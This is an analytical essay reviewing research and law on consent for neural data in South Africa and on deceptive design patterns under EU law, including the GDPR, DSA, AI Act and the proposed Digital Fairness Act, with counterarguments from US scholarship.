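In *Decoding the Brain, Respecting the Person* (2025), Botes, Labuschaigne and colleagues discuss data from devices such as EEG headsets, which record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They argue that these data can reveal thoughts and emotions, are hard to anonymise and may later be used for purposes that nobody foresaw. They consider a single signature inadequate and propose that people consent separately to different uses, such as diagnosis, training an algorithm and commercial products. Researchers would then check in with them regularly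 so that they can change or withdraw their consent. This would put into practice Botes's earlier demand that respect for autonomy extend over time.

They also question the assumption that people make such decisions alone. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy often summed up as "I am because we are", and want to let family members, elders or spiritual leaders take part. In some rural South African communities, people regard the head as the home of ancestral wisdom, so a researcher who wants to attach electrodes may need to give a medical explanation and also acknowledge this belief with a ritual.

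This differs from the 2022 article, which centred on the individual's own choices. The group does not want the community to overrule the individual, so it pairs consultation with safeguards for individual autonomy. But it acknowledges a risk of paternalism where elders judge whether someone is "ready" to decide. By Botes's earlier standard, pressure from an elder could encumber a choice as much as a pop-up does.

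The group's main example is The Lαβ, a research initiative whose participants choose whether, how and when to see their own brain data, often with input from family or spiritual advisers. Two of the five authors work there. The example shows that researchers can run consent this way, but the group reports no measurements of whether participants understood more or felt freer to refuse, so it doesn't show that the approach works better.

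Regular check-ins would be difficult to reproduce on a video feed. A researcher can sit down and talk with a participant, but on a platform the check-in would be another box that users dismiss by reflex, and the company designing it would want them to agree.

Botes and colleagues want South Africa to amend its data protection act, POPIA, to list neural data as special personal information and give them stronger protection. They also call for separate "neurorights" for the brain and mind. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno had suggested in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017) that existing human rights may not be sufficient, and named four new ones: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Cognitive liberty covers the freedom to alter one's mental states with neurotechnology and the freedom to refuse.

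Ligthart and colleagues, who include Ienca and Andorno, describe three positions without choosing between them. Supporters of new rights argue that nobody could have foreseen these technologies when states adopted the existing rights, and that new ones would quickly close the gap in protection. Others agree that protection falls short but want courts to reinterpret the rights to privacy, freedom of thought and mental integrity. Some think existing rights are enough as they are, a view the group often hears in policy discussions but seldom finds in academic work.

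South Africa looks like a good candidate for reinterpretation because its constitution already protects dignity, privacy, and the freedom and security of the person. Botes and her colleagues find gaps mostly in ordinary statutes, which does not mean courts would refuse to apply the constitutional rights to brain data. In their next paper, *Contextualising Mental Privacy in South Africa* (2026), Botes, Labuschaigne and colleagues again propose changing POPIA, this time to list both neural and mental health data explicitly. They also give a historical reason for taking care with consent. Under apartheid, the authorities subjected Black South Africans to forced searches and coercive psychiatric interventions, and the researchers believe this still affects people's trust in medical institutions.

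Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law give special protection to brain activity and the information derived from it. Its Supreme Court has since ordered the deletion of brainwave data collected by a consumer headset. Chileans therefore have a written right, a court to enforce it and a remedy, none of which Botes included in her 2022 proposals.

However, a right limited to brain activity would not help the late-night viewer, because the platform tailors its feed to what people watch and when they stop, without recording their brains. Listing mental health data in POPIA might help a little more, if the category included a platform's guess that a viewer is depressed. Even then, the law would restrict how the company used that guess but would not stop it from building an endless feed.

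## Can European law protect people from deceptive design?

European law applies to the design of a feed, at least on the largest platforms. *Who is vulnerable to deceptive design patterns?* (Rossi, Carli and colleagues, 2024), which Botes wrote with five co-authors from law, psychology and the social sciences, examines which people deceptive designs put most at risk and how well three EU laws protect them. All six contributed to the first draft, but the authorship note names Botes as a main author only of the legal analysis, equally with Arianna Rossi, Rachele Carli and Angelica Fernandez. Her colleagues did most of the work on the account of vulnerability and the recommendations.

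### Who is vulnerable?

The group divides digital vulnerability into two parts, how likely a design is to sway someone and how badly that would harm them. Risk assessors also define risk by likelihood and severity, so a company could include vulnerability in the assessments it already makes.

One of the group's examples, a real fitness app, shows why severity matters. By default, the app showed each user's location to anyone else using it nearby, because its makers wanted athletes to meet and motivate one another. The location could also reveal where a person lived and which route they ran. That is a privacy risk for anyone, but for someone who has fled a violent partner it is a physical danger. The survivor is no more likely than other users to overlook the setting, but the harm from overlooking it is more severe.

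A list of vulnerable groups would probably miss this person. In their 2023 guidelines on deceptive design, the EU's data protection authorities mention children, older people, people with visual impairments and people with weak digital skills. Rossi and colleagues don't object to special protection for such groups, but they think a fixed list leaves out adults whose circumstances make them vulnerable, sometimes only for a while. They also reject the opposite view, that everyone is equally vulnerable because everyone relies on the same mental shortcuts. That view obscures the difference between the athlete and the survivor and implies that education or better information would be enough.

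The group holds that anyone can be vulnerable, but that layers of circumstances make some people more so. Some layers belong to the market, such as the concentration of data in a few companies. Others belong to a person's surroundings, such as schooling or a family that can help, or to their state at the time, such as fatigue. The group describes teenagers who may know that a scarcity message is fake but buy the item anyway to fit in with those who have it, so exposing the trick would not help them much.

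The evidence that some people are easier to sway is mixed. Of the studies the group reviews, one links less education to more trouble recognising deceptive designs and another links it to more trouble resisting them, but a third found no significant effect of education or income. One experiment found that younger people fell for some designs more often, while a survey found that older people had more trouble identifying them. Anastasia Sergeeva, one of the six authors, has since studied the role of personality. In *Dark Patterns to Nudge Them All?*, Schilling and Sergeeva (2026) developed a framework that links personality traits to susceptibility in online shops, and tested it in a preregistered experiment with 964 people. They also say that little is known about what makes people more or less vulnerable. A company that has to predict who will fall for a design therefore has little evidence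 to use, and can more easily work out who would suffer most from it.

### What the three laws cover

The GDPR does not mention dark patterns, but several of its rules apply to them. Article 4(11) requires consent to be unambiguous, and in *Planet49* (2019) the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box does not meet that standard. Article 25 requires data protection by default. Default settings may not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention, which seems to rule out the fitness app's location setting. The broadest rule is the fairness principle in Article 5(1)(a), which the data protection authorities regard as the main one that deceptive designs violate. If processing is likely to create a high risk for people, Article 35 also requires the company to assess its impact beforehand.

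The GDPR covers only personal data, though. A shop can show every visitor the same false stock figure without using any.

Article 25(1) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, prohibits online platforms from building interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The Act's recitals cover distortion "either on purpose or in effect", so a regulator does not have to establish whose intention lay behind a design, which is the problem Graff raised.

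However, Article 25(2) excludes practices already covered by the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling. Most deceptive designs are used to get people's data or money, so most fall under one of those two laws. The GDPR covers cookie banners, for example, and the directive covers false scarcity claims. Botes and her three co-authors therefore call the scope of Article 25 narrow. The article still has some force. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the DSA, partly over its blue checkmark, which suggested that X had verified an account although anyone could buy one.

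Articles 34 and 35 matter more for the late-night viewer of the video feed. They apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including risks to fundamental rights and to physical and mental well-being. They must then reduce those risks, if necessary by changing the interface (Article 35(1)(a)). The recitals mention designs that may encourage behavioural addiction. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached these duties because it had not adequately assessed or reduced the harm that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations could cause. This finding is not a ruling, and TikTok can contest it.

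The AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to Botes's original subject. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system also materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm".

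The first ban can cover manipulation that people are aware of, which Botes and her three co-authors welcome. Their view departs from her 2022 article, which defined manipulation as hidden.

They are less happy with the wording of the Act, which does not define its key terms. Designers routinely give assistants human-like voices, or robots unnecessary eyes, to make them easier to use. Taken literally, the ban could treat every AI system as deceptive. Whether it applied would then depend on whether the harm was significant, and there is no settled way to judge that. One late night on a video feed would hardly qualify, but a year of them might, since the recitals allow for harm that accumulates. Someone would still have to show that the feed had caused it. The four also regret that the final Article 5(1)(b) leaves out personality traits, which Schilling and Sergeeva study and which an earlier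 parliamentary text had included.

The bans have applied since February 2025. That month the Commission published non-binding guidelines that distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which it describes as transparent and respectful of autonomy. Botes had made nearly the same distinction in 2022. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems, which include managing risks throughout a system's life, until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

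### Risk assessment or fixed bans?

Every one of these bans has gaps, but Botes and her three co-authors prefer risk assessment to a longer list of forbidden designs. Risk assessment is a legal duty on a company to identify the harms its product may cause and to reduce them. They argue that well-meaning designers sometimes manipulate people, and that designers often cannot tell whether their design is persuasive or manipulative. The answer may depend on the context, which a blacklist cannot take into account, and technology keeps changing. A duty to assess risks also makes someone responsible for asking the questions, which Botes's five-question test did not do.

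The paper also describes practical obstacles, in a part that Rossi led. When it appeared, nobody had settled how to carry out the assessments that the DSA requires, and the available methods for AI sometimes conflicted. An assessment of a single app can hardly account for conditions across the whole market, such as the competition for attention that spreads these designs. Continuous assessment is also expensive and may clash with a company's deadlines.

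A standard method would cost less, but it might miss the cases Rossi and colleagues care about. A form with questions about children and older people would not have led the fitness app's makers to think of abusive partners. Rossi and colleagues therefore want companies to involve affected people and the organisations that work with them.

Companies also assess themselves and profit from a favourable result. Regulators can challenge the assessment, as the Commission did with TikTok, but only after people have used the product for some time. A ban seems better for clear cases. A false stock figure is unacceptable in any context, and a small shop should not need a risk assessment to know that. The group's argument for flexibility is much stronger for notifications, defaults and recommendations, which can help one user and harm another.

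### From transparency to fairness

Botes's 2022 test began with disclosure, but in 2024 she and three co-authors argued that transparency alone cannot correct an imbalance of power. Being told what a company does with their data does not enable people to move their friends to another network or refuse software that their employer requires.

They turn instead to fairness, which under the data protection authorities' guidelines excludes processing that is "unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected, or misleading". What people know still affects whether processing is unexpected or misleading, but not whether it is detrimental or discriminatory, so a company could act unfairly even if its notice were complete and honest. Only the emphasis has changed since 2022, because the earlier test also covered exploitation. Four people share the section equally, so it is impossible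 to tell how much of the change is Botes's own.

Interviews by Sánchez Chamorro, another of the six authors, show how people with few resources see disclosure. For *Resisting the "Matrix"* (2025), Sánchez Chamorro spoke in 2023 with 19 people aged 17 to 28 in Spain. A charity had identified them as at risk of social exclusion, and most were migrants. They tried to reserve a flight and shop for clothes on real websites, discussed bad experiences online and looked at examples of manipulative designs.

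Most participants knew websites try to steer them, but they regarded this as normal marketing and blamed themselves when it worked. "It is our fault because we are not informed", one said. They believed more information would protect them, yet many doubted they could understand it. One man, who was not fluent in the language, accepted cookies because he thought this would help protect his privacy. Most said no platform influenced them, but when Sánchez Chamorro asked directly, all of them admitted to spending more time or money online than they intended.

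The study shows how people's circumstances can make the effects of deceptive design worse. Two participants looking for opportunities gave away personal data in response to advertisements for supposed jobs or free courses, and several said they stayed on their phones because they were lonely. A clearer privacy notice would not have changed either situation. The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show that these participants were easier to manipulate than anyone else.

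*Regulating Dark Patterns* (Brenncke, 2023) still sees a role for information. It argues that EU consumer law regulates these designs to protect autonomy, and that the law's idea of an autonomous decision comes from the old principle of informing consumers. Brenncke rejects the common criticism that this principle assumes perfectly rational shoppers, and lists designs that undermine legally required information as one of six kinds of autonomy violation. This is compatible with much of what the 2024 paper proposes, because regulators can judge designs by whether they undermine informed decisions, without expecting another notice to repair the damage.

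Rossi and Sánchez Chamorro, who led work on the paper's final recommendations, want businesses to have ready-made fair designs that they can copy as easily as they now copy bad ones. They concede that little will change without economic incentives to use the fair designs.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have not taken positions, so the proposal is not yet law.

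Article 10 of the proposal reuses the wording of Article 25 of the DSA but, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), extends it to every trader with an online interface, which would close the gap the DSA left. The proposal also blacklists designs that would always be unfair, and the Commission could add to the list without a new law. False claims that a product has almost sold out would be illegal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). A vague claim such as "selling fast" might still require a judgment about whether it manipulates people.

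The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. The old directive lists infirmity, age and credulity, and the new text adds any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see this as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances and not only from membership of a category, which the 2024 paper argued for. But "gravity" is a strict requirement that might cover a bereavement but probably not the tiredness of someone watching videos at midnight.

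A different clause might help that viewer more. Sibony and colleagues point out that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that the rules on unfair practices protect. A company could then no longer argue that those rules don't apply because nobody bought anything.

The proposal would also give users an off switch for addictive features, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Digital Fairness Act*. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the package but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), she cites the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. An off switch saves time only for people who use it. The young people in Spain already blamed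 themselves for not avoiding manipulative designs, and they could blame themselves for not using the switch too.

The proposal offers weaker protection against the targeting that worried Botes most. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in the proposal's text. Article 12 prohibits profiling for advertisements only when a trader knows with reasonable certainty that someone is a minor, or uses especially sensitive data, such as health data. Advertisers could still target people at their loneliest hour if they did so without using such data.

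### Are new laws the answer?

Gregory Dickinson, an American law professor, argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that making new laws against dark patterns is a mistake. He sees fake countdown timers, invented scarcity and hidden subscription boxes as ordinary deception in a new form. In the United States, fraud law and consumer protection statutes already prohibit them, and the statutes do not require proof of intent to deceive. Milder tactics, such as a preselected newsletter box, are annoying but easy to avoid, and customers can go elsewhere. He adds that laws written for one technology soon become outdated, and that large companies tend to influence them to their own advantage.

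Dickinson (2024), in *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, sees enforcement as the real problem. He reports that Americans filed 358,882 complaints of online fraud in 2023, almost twice as many as in 2019, while the federal regulator could pursue only a few dozen cases a year. Some schemes take so little from each victim that nobody has a reason to sue, so he wants the regulator to concentrate on the cases that private lawsuits cannot reach. He warns that broad restrictions on data tools would make legitimate products worse and more expensive, while scammers would ignore them.

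Although Dickinson writes about American law, part of his argument applies to Europe. The EU directive against misleading practices dates from 2005, yet deceptive designs were still common in online shops in 2023. Botes had also complained about a lack of enforcement, and the Commission seems to have reached a similar conclusion. The Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers this the more important reason for turning the directive into a regulation. The Commission could then fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

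His warning about innovation is harder to apply here. He supports it mainly with history and economic theory, and it concerns restrictions on general-purpose technology. A ban on false stock figures still lets a shop use any technology. The warning is stronger against vague prohibitions, because a designer who cannot tell persuasion from manipulation may avoid useful reminders as well as harmful ones.

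Existing law also protects people less when nothing on the screen is false. The video feed displays no claims about itself, and its viewers are enjoying it at half past eleven, so they do not switch to another service. The fitness app's users could have left, but some may never have known that strangers could see where they ran.
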